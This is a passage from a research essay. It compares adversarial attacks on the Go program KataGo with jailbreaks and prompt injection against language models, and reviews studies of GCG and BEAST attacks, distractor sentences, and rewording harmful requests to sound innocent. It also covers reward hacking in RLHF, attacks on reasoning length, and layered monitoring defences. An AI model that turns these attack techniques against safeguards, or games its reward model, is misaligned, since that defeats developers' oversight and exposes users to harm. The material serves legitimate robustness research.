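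No published study appears to have tested these transformers against ring positions or a newly trained adversary. The change of design alone offers little reassurance, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also lost to a cyclic attack, though it had far less training than KataGo's.

KataGo's published ratings can't show whether a network resists the cyclic attack. They are based on more than two million games, all between KataGo networks, and the developers warn that this may inflate them slightly. The developers include a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but this helps only if one of those networks uses the attack. The 2022 network reached the top of the same ratings while it was losing 97% of its games to the cyclic adversary.

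## What the game results implied for language models

In July 2024 Adam Gleave, who had worked on both the robot and the Go attacks, said that because Go programs were so hard to defend, jailbreaks in ChatGPT were unlikely to be fixed soon. By then people had been jailbreaking ChatGPT for a year and a half. Judging how much the game results predicted requires separating what the researchers wrote before chatbots came under attack from what they wrote afterwards.

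### Who said what, and when

In 2019 Gleave and colleagues drew conclusions only about deep reinforcement learning. They argued that policies trained by self-play can look strong and still have serious failures that are hard to find, and urged careful testing. When Gleave discussed the robots on the AI safety podcast AXRP in 2020, he again drew a lesson about how people do reinforcement learning.

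In the first Go preprint, released at the start of November 2022, Wang and colleagues concluded that better capabilities don't always bring adequate robustness. They named automated trading and self-driving cars as areas where this could be dangerous. OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks later, on 30 November, and within days users were getting round its refusals, for example by asking it to play a character. The general principle was applied to chatbots only after these jailbreaks began.

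The researchers were also more hopeful in the preprint than in the later papers. They then had only the pass attack, which failed against deeper search, so they thought search might be a viable defence. They also suggested that adversarial training might work better on professional-level programs than it had on the robots, because stronger players might have fewer distinct weaknesses. The cyclic attack, made public in January 2023, showed that search was not a viable defence for KataGo, and the defence experiments of 2024 gave evidence against the suggestion about adversarial training.

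Explicit statements about language came later. In July 2023, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues) listed language-processing systems among those that adversarial inputs can fool. It gave the example that adding one distracting sentence to a paragraph can ruin a model's performance without affecting people. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues cited the failures of large language models as already established. Gleave's remark about ChatGPT appeared the next month in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* In the same article, Stephen Casper, an MIT computer scientist who was not an author of the study, called the Go work some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models reliably behave as intended.

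Nobody on the team publicly predicted that chatbots would be vulnerable to jailbreaks. In 2024, Gleave did predict that jailbreaks would be hard to eliminate, a claim that later events can test. His group also studied language models directly, rather than relying only on the analogy with Go. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists him as an author of both the Go defence paper and a study of how robustness changes as language models grow, both from that year.

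### What people already knew

Much of this lesson was known before anyone attacked KataGo. Image classifiers had matched or beaten people on standard tests and still failed on adversarial examples, and Wang and colleagues started from that observation. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) described machine-learning systems as fragile, rarely right on every test case, and impossible to make error-free with short patches to their code. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), recorded before the Go preprint, Ziegler, a researcher at Redwood Research, described an attempt to use adversarial training to make a filter for fan-fiction-style stories extremely reliable. In September 2022, people showed that a line of text could make GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, ignore its instructions.

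KataGo was vulnerable to adversarial policies even though it played Go far above human level and had trained against an opponent from the start. According to Gleave, McLean and colleagues, many people had expected such weaknesses to disappear once systems became capable enough, reasoning that a classifier that understood pictures as well as a human wouldn't be fooled by a little static. Image classifiers could not refute this, because one could always say that they didn't yet see as well as people.

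It is hard to establish how surprising this was. Gleave didn't survey the field beforehand, which he later regretted, so the only record of what it expected is his memory. He recalled that when he began the project, about half the people who gave him an opinion thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness, and the other half thought weaknesses obviously existed and weren't worth demonstrating. Both groups were usually very confident. Gleave himself had expected weaknesses to exist but didn't know how hard they would be to find, and the results persuaded him that robustness improves less with scale than he had thought.

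### Five claims to test

The game results suggest five claims about language models, each of which could turn out to be false.

1. Higher average ability does not by itself remove simple worst-case failures. KataGo beats every human and misses threats that beginners see. The claim leaves room for some improvement, since Gleave noted that image classifiers become less vulnerable when they train on more data. It would be wrong if language models stopped making elementary mistakes, and became hard to jailbreak, just by becoming more capable.

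2. More computation at the time of use helps without closing the gap. Deeper search made KataGo harder to beat, but the cyclic adversary still won most games at ten million visits. For a language model, the nearest thing to search is writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Evidence against the claim would be reasoning that cuts attack success rates to almost nothing, or that has no effect on them.

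3. Training on known attacks does not stop new ones. The retrained robots and the defended versions of KataGo learned to beat the attacks they had trained on, then lost to fresh ones. A fixed attack can't test this claim, because a model that resists it may only have learned that one attack. The test has to use an adaptive attack.

4. Attacks carry over between systems, and people can learn them. Gleave, McLean and colleagues report that Go enthusiasts have since used the cyclic attack against two more programs, Sai and Fine Art. An attacker can therefore practise on a program she has and use the trick on one she can't examine. In Go the idea carried over far better than the trained adversary did.

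5. Trained attackers find weaknesses that ordinary use misses. Years of use by professionals had not exposed KataGo's trouble with rings. The comparison is less favourable for language models, because Go players were trying to get better at Go, while many chatbot users deliberately try to break the chatbot. A trained attacker would have to find something that those users had missed, or find it with much less effort.

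Finding a weakness this way can also depend on patience. After the team patched KataGo against the pass attack, the new adversary they trained made so little progress that they considered cancelling the run. They left it going because they had idle processors, and a few days later its win rate jumped. If they had stopped, they might have concluded that the patch had made KataGo safe.

### The argument from an easy case

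Tseng and colleagues argue that if researchers can't make a strongly superhuman program robust in a domain as well defined as Go, making open-ended applications robust will probably be harder still. Go programs outperform people by a wider margin than language models do.

Attackers also have far fewer options in Go than against a language model. There are about $10^{25}$ ways to place ten stones in order on an empty board. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token messages, and prompts can run to many thousands of tokens.

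But the argument works only if Go programs are easier to defend than language models overall, and in some ways they are harder. A Go program must move on every turn, however strange the position looks, while a language model can refuse or ask what the user means. The cyclic adversary had more than a hundred moves to set its trap, and any win counted. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get dangerous instructions needs those particular instructions, and needs them to be correct. KataGo also learned almost entirely from games against itself, whereas a language model has read an enormous variety of human writing, including descriptions of tricks and scams.

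Nobody had designed KataGo to be robust, so Tseng and colleagues initially hoped that deliberate effort might succeed. Their own attempt failed, but its budget was tiny by the standards of a large AI company. The Go results are therefore strong evidence that skill doesn't automatically make a system robust, but weaker evidence that an expensive, determined defence of a different kind of system must fail.

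### Matching the parts

Each part of the Go attack has a rough counterpart in an attack on a language model:

| Part | Go | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victim | A frozen KataGo network and its search | A model whose weights stay fixed between updates, with any filters around it |
| Adversary | A policy trained against the victim | A person, or a program that writes prompts |
| Legal moves | Stones on the board, or a pass | Any text the attacker can send, or plant where the model will read it |
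| Winning condition | More points than the victim | A forbidden answer (jailbreak) or an obeyed instruction (prompt injection) |

The attacker's problem also looks much like exploitability. Let $x$ be the attacker's text, $y$ the model's response, and $J(x,y)$ a judge that returns 1 if the attack has succeeded and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants

$$\max_{x} \; \Pr_{y \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid x)}\big[J(x,y) = 1\big]$$

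where $\pi_v$ is again the victim's policy. As in Go, any successful attack gives a lower bound on this maximum, and a failed one shows little.

The rules of Go settle who has won, but deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful takes judgement. Researchers often leave that decision to another model, which can be wrong. An attacker that trains against an automatic judge may learn to fool the judge instead of the victim, much as one Go adversary learned to exploit the 900-move limit in its training games.

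A low attack success rate can also be worthless. A Go program with zero exploitability plays perfectly, but a language model can get its attack success rate to zero by refusing every request, and nobody would use it. Developers want to limit both successful attacks and refusals of legitimate requests, but they can usually reduce one by allowing more of the other. A measured improvement in robustness therefore means little unless one also knows how many harmless requests the model now refuses.

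### Where the comparison breaks down

A jailbreak is a different kind of failure from KataGo's loss of a ring of stones, which happens because KataGo misjudges the position. A jailbroken model may understand the request and answer it well, but it has failed because its developer trained it not to answer. Greater ability can make this failure worse, since a more knowledgeable model can reveal more dangerous information. The closest counterpart to KataGo's blunder is a language model getting an easy question wrong. A prompt injection falls somewhere between the two, because the model carries out the task competently but misjudges whose instructions to follow.

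Defenders may have an advantage with language models that they lacked with KataGo, whose forecasts gave almost no warning that it was about to lose. A language model that is about to explain how to make a weapon has to work with that information, and often writes about it in its reasoning first. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave says that his team can usually jailbreak a model, but that it is really hard to stop the model from mentioning the harmful thing it is about to do. A separate program can look for such mentions in the model's reasoning, even when the model has failed to refuse.

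Language models also learn differently. They first train by predicting text that people wrote, and their later training uses little or no self-play. If KataGo misses rings because self-play stops exploring, the Go results are weak evidence about language models. If the cause is that large rings are rare and varied, then any system that learns from examples could have similar blind spots where its training data is sparse. Experiments with other Go networks somewhat favour the second explanation, but they aren't conclusive.

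Finally, a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it. The cyclic adversary played millions of games against a copy of KataGo that never changed or detected the attack. A company could detect an account that sent thousands of similar attacks, block it, and retrain the model. Tseng and colleagues regard this kind of defence as a change in the threat model. It does not protect models whose weights are public, because anyone can copy those models and attack them in private, as the researchers did with KataGo.

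The Cognitive Revolution lists the layers that now protect some commercial models, including training to refuse, monitors that read inputs, reasoning and outputs, and later checks on suspicious accounts. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with one layer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines which case is closer to the truth for AI safety methods in general. The Go results give some reason for worry, because three separately developed programs misjudged the same rings. An adaptive attacker will also look for weaknesses the layers share.

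Gleave has become more hopeful about defence in depth, the strategy of layering several safeguards. In *Full-Stack AI Safety*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he argues that careful planning and design could make it work. The host describes him as having been "until recently fairly bearish" about defences against people who want to use AI to do great harm. His argument is compatible with what he said in 2024, which was about patching the model itself.

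### A curiosity about Go

Some readers doubted that the Go results meant much beyond Go. One commenter called the cyclic attack a curiosity at best, because researchers probably knew its cause, the large loops that can form on a Go board, and new training would almost certainly fix it. The prediction about training was wrong, since KataGo still lost to new attacks using these loops after more than a year of training on them.

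A more careful version of this view, which is harder to refute, holds that hidden weaknesses matter only where somebody profits from finding them. Hardly anyone has a reason to attack Go programs, so a developer can repair each weakness as it turns up and may never hear of another. That is a good reason not to worry about Go. But people can profit from finding weaknesses in chatbots, and even more from finding them in an assistant that can read its user's email and spend money, so the same argument implies that language models will face a much more persistent search.

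Another reader drew nearly the opposite conclusion and took the results as evidence that deep learning lacks something important in human intelligence. If so, future systems might also be less dangerous than many people fear. The usual answer is that a system can do a lot of damage without being robust to every attack. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist whom Scientific American interviewed, was also wary of inferring that people will keep important cognitive advantages for long. He concluded from the results that nobody fully understands the systems now in use.

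### Reward models that the trained model can fool

The most detailed disagreement was about training. Before the Go team commented on ChatGPT's jailbreaks, Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the worst danger comes from exploitable "helper" systems, which guide or check a main system while it learns. An exploitable main system with good aims might be able to repair itself, but a main system that learns from an exploitable helper may never acquire good aims.

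The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model $\hat{r}$ learns to predict which answers they prefer. The language model's policy $\pi$ then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat{r}(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

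The first term is the average predicted rating of its answers. The second is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from an earlier version of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Without the penalty, this set-up is like the one that beat KataGo, because the language model trains to get the best result it can against a frozen network, the reward model. If the reward model overrates long and confident answers, for instance, the language model will learn to write those, whether or not they are true. Gleave, McLean and colleagues warned that a main system could score higher by exploiting its helper, such as a reward model, than by doing its task. This is known as reward hacking. They proposed work on fault-tolerant alignment, which uses training methods that still succeed when the helper has weaknesses.

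A commenter replied that RLHF is already fault-tolerant, because the reward model only has to be right about the sort of answers the language model currently gives. When the language model exploits a flaw in the reward model, people give the bad answers low ratings, the reward model learns from those ratings, and training continues. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much between corrections. A weak reward model therefore mostly reduces sample efficiency, so people have to supply more ratings. The commenter added that sample efficiency seemed fine in practice and was improving as models grew, that companies had every commercial reason to improve it further, and that much the same argument applies to more elaborate forms of oversight.

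Gleave accepted most of this for ordinary RLHF. At worst, he wrote, the language model would go from one exploit to the next without settling, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. He still thought weak helpers could be a serious problem, because they might make the number of ratings needed grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task rather than linearly, and no fixed improvement in efficiency would make up for that. He also doubted that RLHF was as efficient as it looked. GPT-4 and Claude behaved much better than models that merely imitate internet text, but he considered that a low bar, and people mostly hear about the tasks on which RLHF has worked.

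The commenter's case is stronger than the comparison with Go suggests. A reward model only has to hold up until training ends, whereas a deployed Go program has to withstand every future opponent. Tseng and colleagues also found that learning to resist an attack takes far less computation than finding one, and in RLHF the language model finds attacks on the reward model as part of its ordinary training.

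But all of this relies on people recognising bad answers. They can recognise a rude reply or a captured ring of stones, but may not be able to spot a mistake in a long proof or a large computer program. Gleave's main reply was that nobody supplies the correction in such cases. The best solution he could see was a helper that says "I don't know" whenever a person could not judge, including when someone has built the input to fool it, and leaves those cases to a slower method of oversight. He thought this might be a fair bit easier than making the helper fully robust, which he suspected was impossible. But the helper would still have to detect adversarial inputs, and as far as he knew, researchers were a long way from solving that.

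## Simple errors in capable language models, and the effects of scale and reasoning

The language-model failure most like KataGo's blunders is a wrong answer to an easy question, and a change that wouldn't confuse a person can sometimes cause one. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for irrelevant sentences that they could add to any mathematics problem to make a model get it wrong.

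Their main target was DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which makes it slow and expensive to attack thousands of times. The researchers developed the attack on V3, a DeepSeek model that answers more directly, and then tried the successful attacks on R1. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate the attacks. It added text before or after a problem, checked that the problem's meaning hadn't changed, and revised the text after each failure, for up to 20 rounds.

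The researchers started with 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 already got wrong. For 574 of the remaining 1,618 (35%), the attacker found an altered version that V3 answered incorrectly. Some of these errors would probably have happened anyway, since a model that gets a problem right once may still get it wrong in one of 20 more tries. R1 also got 114 of the 574 altered problems wrong. The researchers checked those 114 by hand and found that only about 60% still meant the same as the original problem. R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of that group, which leaves roughly 55 problems, or 3% of the 1,618.

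From these they picked three sentences that don't depend on the problem, and added each one to 225 problems from nine collections. They also tested a smaller model that had learned from R1's answers. The table shows how many times more often each model erred than on the unaltered problems:

| Added text | R1 | Smaller model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.9 |
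| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Chance probably explains part of the tripling in the last row, because the figure seems to count an error under any of the three sentences, which gives the model three chances to go wrong. R1 got 1.5% of the unaltered problems wrong, and 4.5% wrong with at least one of the sentences. If errors fell on problems at random, three runs with no added text would produce at least one error on 4.4% of them (1 − 0.985³). The true figure would be lower, since real errors tend to fall on the same hard problems.

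The rows for single sentences are a fairer measure. If the results number the sentences in the order the paper introduces them, the sentence about cats made no difference to R1 in those rows, although according to the paper's summary it more than doubles the chance of an error. In one of the paper's examples, the model's answer is also wrong before the attack and correct after it. Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's, so Bob weighs 160 pounds. The paper lists 171.43 as the answer before the attack and 160 as the answer after it. These problems are in the first version, from March 2025, which Rajeev and colleagues revised that July.

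The suggested answer does seem to have an effect, as one of R1's solutions shows. The problem gives two sides of a triangle, 86 and 97, and asks for the third, which is 61. R1 solved it correctly in 2,346 tokens. With the question about 175 added, R1 used 16,420 tokens. It misapplied a theorem about circles, found that its candidate lengths led to contradictions, and then answered 175 on the grounds that the problem had suggested it.

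The added sentences often made responses longer even when the answer stayed right. Responses grew to more than one and a half times their original length in 28% of cases for R1 and 26% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Response length also varies between runs of the same problem, so the attack did not cause all of this increase.

This weakness is much milder than KataGo's. The cyclic adversary beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, while the worst single sentence raised R1's error rate from 1.5% to about 3%. The comparison favors R1, because the adversary in Go chose each move in response to KataGo's, while in R1's test the same sentence had to work on every problem. A person who can solve these problems would ignore the sentence about savings, but R1 sometimes did not. R1 came out in January 2025, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models of late 2026 make such mistakes.

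### Model size without safety training

The first claim drawn from Go was that greater ability doesn't by itself remove simple worst-case failures. Testing this requires models that differ in ability but not in safety training, and companies rarely release such a series. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues made their own series at FAR.AI by turning ordinary language models into classifiers.

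They used models from two families. Pythia is a set of research models, and the versions they attacked have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is newer, and they used versions with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two labels, then trained the model on 20,000 examples of a task.

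Some of the tasks are very easy. In one, the model is told to decide which of two words is longer and to ignore everything after the second word. In another, it compares two passwords and grants access if they match. The other four tasks are spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, judging which of two conversations shows the more helpful assistant, and judging which shows the more harmless one.

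An attack adds a few tokens of gibberish to the end of the text, which leaves the right answer unchanged. Howe and colleagues used three ways of choosing them:

- The simplest tries ten random tokens, then another ten, until the model errs or the budget runs out.
- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) needs access to the model's weights. In each round it uses the gradient to find promising replacements for single tokens, tries 128 of them, and keeps the best.
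- BEAST needs no such access. It builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most damaging versions at each step.

They measured the attack success rate as the share of examples that the model classifies correctly without the attack and incorrectly with it. This excludes examples that the model gets wrong even without the attack, which would otherwise make a small model's lack of ability look like a lack of robustness.

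Larger models were much more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and showed no clear gain on helpfulness. Howe and colleagues suspect that size matters less for Qwen because even its small models trained on a huge amount of text, much of it written by larger models.

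They also tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had gone through safety training, on harmful requests. Here the larger models were consistently more robust. The researchers think the safety training explains the difference, because in their other experiments larger models learned more from each example of an attack.

This result supports the claim from Go fairly well. The word-length task is very simple, yet models that did it well on ordinary inputs were still vulnerable to gibberish they had been told to ignore. The main reservation is that none of the models is large by the standards of commercial chatbots, so the experiment can't rule out that much larger models would be more robust.

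*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about jailbreaks by measuring how much computation an attacker needs. It compares chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters under two attacks, GCG and JailBroken. The larger models took more computation to attack, but they weren't correspondingly harder to jailbreak, and the benefit of size depended on the attack. Part of the increase is simply because each query to a larger model takes more computation, even if the model is no more robust.

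### What adversarial training adds

Howe and colleagues then trained their classifiers on attacks. In each round they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of pooled examples and ordinary text. After five rounds, attack success rates on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought them below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. By contrast, the Go program that went through nine rounds of adversarial training became somewhat weaker at Go.

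To compare models of different sizes, they expressed the cost of an attack as a fraction of the compute used for the victim's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Call this fraction $\kappa$ and the attack success rate $\rho$. In their data, success rises with compute roughly as

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

The left-hand side is the odds that the attack succeeds, $b$ sets how vulnerable the model is to begin with, and $a$ sets how quickly the odds rise with extra compute. A defence can help by lowering either $a$ or $b$.

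On the spam task, an attack using one millionth of the pretraining compute on a single email succeeded against the undefended Pythia models 50% of the time. After the researchers used 0.001% of the pretraining compute for adversarial training, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Pretraining the largest Pythia model took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, so the defence took $2 \times 10^{17}$ and each attack $2 \times 10^{16}$. The defence therefore used as much compute as attacks on ten emails, but it only had to be done once to help protect every later email.

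The attacker's odds fell from even to worse than 1 to 9. To make them even again, she would have to multiply $\kappa^{a}$ by more than nine. That would take more than nine times as much compute per email if $a$ is 1, and more than 81 times as much if $a$ is ½.

This sounds like a clear win for the defender, but Howe and colleagues found that attackers gain ground as both sides spend more. They asked how much attack compute $A$ it takes to succeed 2% of the time after a given amount $D$ of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales the results lie near a straight line, which means that

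$$A \propto D^{s}$$

and the slope $s$ was below 1 for every size of model. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled her spending would force the attacker to spend only 1.4 times as much. The slope shows who gains as budgets grow, though, and not who is ahead at any particular budget. Larger models also started from a better position, and the researchers think that if this continues, a large enough model could eventually cost more to attack than to defend. That is an extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters.

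Larger models also generalised better to other attacks, but only to those that closely resembled the ones in training. Models trained against GCG resisted BEAST, a weaker attack, whatever their size. When the researchers moved the gibberish from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, no model reliably resisted. A person would see all of these as the same trick, just as they would see different rings of stones in Go as much alike.

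### More reasoning before answering

The second claim from Go was that more computation at the time of use helps but doesn't remove the vulnerability. In early 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested a very similar idea in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They noted that bigger models had brought little robustness, and cited a study in which models with more pretraining compute did worse on jailbreak tests. They then tested whether letting a model reason for longer would do better, using o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models.

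Many of the tests use arithmetic because the right answer is not in doubt. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore a block of text between two markers. The attacker writes that block, trying to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer.

In one attack, the block contains many worked examples in which the answer is always 42. When o1 was given 22 such examples followed by the question 66 × 53, its reasoning included the option of following the pattern and answering 42. The reasoning then stated that the examples were inside the block it had to ignore, and o1 calculated the product and answered 3,498.

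The attack worked more often with more examples in the block, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The success rate fell the same way when another language model wrote the attacks, with up to 25 attempts and feedback after each failure. It also fell in most cases when the researchers hid instructions in a web page that the model had to read. The models had no training against these particular attacks. In a few cases, a little reasoning at first made the attack more successful. Multiplying the answer by seven, as the attacker wanted, takes an extra step, and with very little reasoning the model couldn't follow that instruction.

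The researchers also tried an attack that no ordinary user could carry out. They replaced tokens with arbitrary numbers and tuned those numbers using the model's gradients. More reasoning usually helped here too, but with enough of these artificial tokens, the attack still succeeded at every level of reasoning they tested. In tests on photographs, including some that other researchers had altered to fool an earlier chatbot, a version of o1 classified more images correctly when it reasoned for longer.

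### Requests with an innocent reading

Longer reasoning helped much less against people seeking harmful information. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored each model on the worst tenth of its responses. More reasoning made the models substantially safer against this fixed set of attacks. But when the researchers gave similar requests to the attacking language model and let it invent its own wording, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

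The attacker usually removed the bad intention from the request. For example, it turned a request for ways to hide certain dangerous plans from others into a request for an educational comparison of privacy technologies. The automatic judge still counted the answer as a success for the attacker because it would have been useful for the original purpose. Similarly, o1 refused to explain how to plagiarise without getting caught, but when asked how people had done it in the past, it described their methods in general terms.

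Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules rather than a lack of robustness. A reasonable person could answer the question about privacy, and even human judges often disagreed about such cases. This is a fair defence of the model, but it does little to help anyone trying to stop misuse. An attacker can look for requests with an innocent reading, and the model can't work out who is asking by reasoning for longer.

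In the same study, forty people tried to get o1-preview to break OpenAI's rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm, without knowing which of five levels of reasoning the model was using. The researchers recorded how many attempts each success took, then tried the successful prompts at the other levels.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
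| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Succeeding at the highest level took roughly twice as much work as at the lowest. Each average is based on about 20 successful prompts, so the small differences between the middle levels mean little. Even at the highest level, someone willing to try about two dozen times could usually expect to succeed.

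### The comparison with KataGo's search

OpenAI did not describe exactly how it made its models reason for longer. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, used a method anyone can copy to run similar tests on twelve openly available reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a reasoning budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its budget, they cut off its reasoning and made it answer. If it stopped reasoning early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

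The results matched the pattern OpenAI had found. More reasoning usually helped models resist prompt injection and prompt extraction (in which a user tries to make the model reveal a secret from its instructions). It made almost no difference to whether models refused harmful requests.

These figures can be set beside KataGo's. The last column of the table shows how much the attacker's odds of success fell, on average, each time the victim used ten times as much computation:

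| Victim | Attack | Victim's computation | Attack success rate | Fall in odds per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo | Cyclic | 4,096 to 10 million visits | 97% to 72% | 2.2 times |
| QwQ-32B | Prompt injection | 100 to 16,000 tokens | 65% to 25% | 2.2 times |
| QwQ-32B | Prompt extraction | 100 to 16,000 tokens | 40% to 20% | 1.6 times |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful requests | 100 to 16,000 tokens | 30% to 30% | None |

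For KataGo, the odds fell from 36 to 1 down to 2.6 to 1 as its search grew about 2,400 times. The match with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, is a coincidence. The language-model percentages are approximate, and the uncertainty in KataGo's 72% alone is consistent with a figure anywhere from 1.8 to 2.6. But the comparison does show that extra computation improved both systems, though fairly slowly.

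The cyclic adversary was a stronger attack than the prompt injections because it had trained specifically to beat KataGo. The prompt injections were plain, unrelated instructions placed in a document, and Wu and colleagues did not try to tailor them to the models. An attacker who adapted would presumably succeed more often, so the language-model figures are closer to a best case for robustness.

Some of the language-model results contradict the claim about computation. On arithmetic with a clear rule, o1's failures nearly vanished, while extra reasoning did almost nothing for the open models on harmful requests. Robustness to prompt injection in the open models and to human attacks on o1-preview fell between these extremes, improving steadily but incompletely, as KataGo's did. Go may have been misleading here because its rules are never ambiguous. KataGo only ever struggles to work out what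 will happen, which more search can in principle correct.

### Attacks on the reasoning itself

An opponent in Go can't change how many visits KataGo uses, but the length of a language model's reasoning varies with the prompt, which an attacker may have written. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which left it much more vulnerable to the arithmetic attacks. The prompt worked less well on o1-preview. A company can at least detect this kind of attack, since unusually short reasoning is easy to measure.

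At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, and that attackers could cause this deliberately. The long reasoning may also be a symptom of an attack that is already working. Rajeev and colleagues mention another attack, intended to waste the operator's money, that hides demanding puzzles in documents the model reads. It made models produce up to 46 times as much text.

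Longer reasoning creates a different problem if the attacker can read it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually hide their models' reasoning, but open models show it. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, more reasoning made every result worse. One 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning was free of the injected material about 90% of the time with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, and less than 20% of the time with 16,000. On harmful requests, robustness fell by 20% to 40%.

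They explain this with a simple calculation. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that a chain of $L$ tokens reveals something is at least

$$1 - (1-p)^{L}$$

If $p$ is one in ten thousand, the chance of at least one slip is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. This assumes the risk per token never falls to zero, which it may do once a model has firmly decided to refuse. Even then, if a single slip counts as failure, a chain can never be safer than its beginning.

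How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. In a prompt injection, she wants the model to act, so she gains little if it writes out her instruction and then rejects it, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. If she wants a password or a recipe for a bomb, she can copy it from the reasoning even if the model refuses in its final answer. The reasoning can also help her write the next attack. According to Rajeev and colleagues, one team imitated models' safety reasoning in its prompts and cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2%.

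Hiding the reasoning removes only part of the risk. Contestants in a public competition got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some newer models also use tools while they reason, such as to search the web or run code, so a mistake during the reasoning can have consequences before there is an answer to check. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools as they reasoned. One model made no unsafe calls with a budget of 100 tokens, but made them in about 13% of cases with 8,000 tokens. The tools weren't real, so this evidence is only preliminary.

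### Ability and safety training

A new model usually differs from the previous one in size, reasoning and safety training all at once, so if it is harder to jailbreak, that alone doesn't show which change was responsible. Howe's results with classifiers best isolate the effect of size. Bigger classifiers were only sometimes more robust before they were trained on attacks. That training made classifiers of every size more robust, and the bigger ones needed fewer examples.

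The effect of reasoning is harder to isolate. Zaremba and colleagues didn't train o1 on the attacks they used, but OpenAI had already given it general safety training, and the tests on harmful requests relied on that training. They list four requirements for a model to respond safely under attack: it must distinguish instructions from other text, a rule must cover the case, the model must have learned the rule, and it must be able to apply the rule to an unfamiliar input. They claim only that reasoning helps with the last.

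*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes the hypothesis that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to what the model saw in training. In its experiments, extra reasoning consistently added more robustness to models that were already more robust, and differences in model size did not explain this. Models that started out too fragile gained little. On this view, a modest amount of training on attacks makes a model more robust directly and also makes its reasoning more useful.

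The contrast in Wu's results may have the same cause. In the prompt-injection tests, the prompt told the model not to follow any instructions in the document. Wu and colleagues think longer reasoning helped mainly because the prompt stated this rule, and the model had more opportunity to notice and apply it. For harmful requests, they suggest that ambiguity limits how much reasoning can help. But the harmful-request tests also depended on rules that the model had to have learned in training, and if it had learned them badly, longer reasoning would not have supplied them.

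## Jailbreak defences against attackers who adapt

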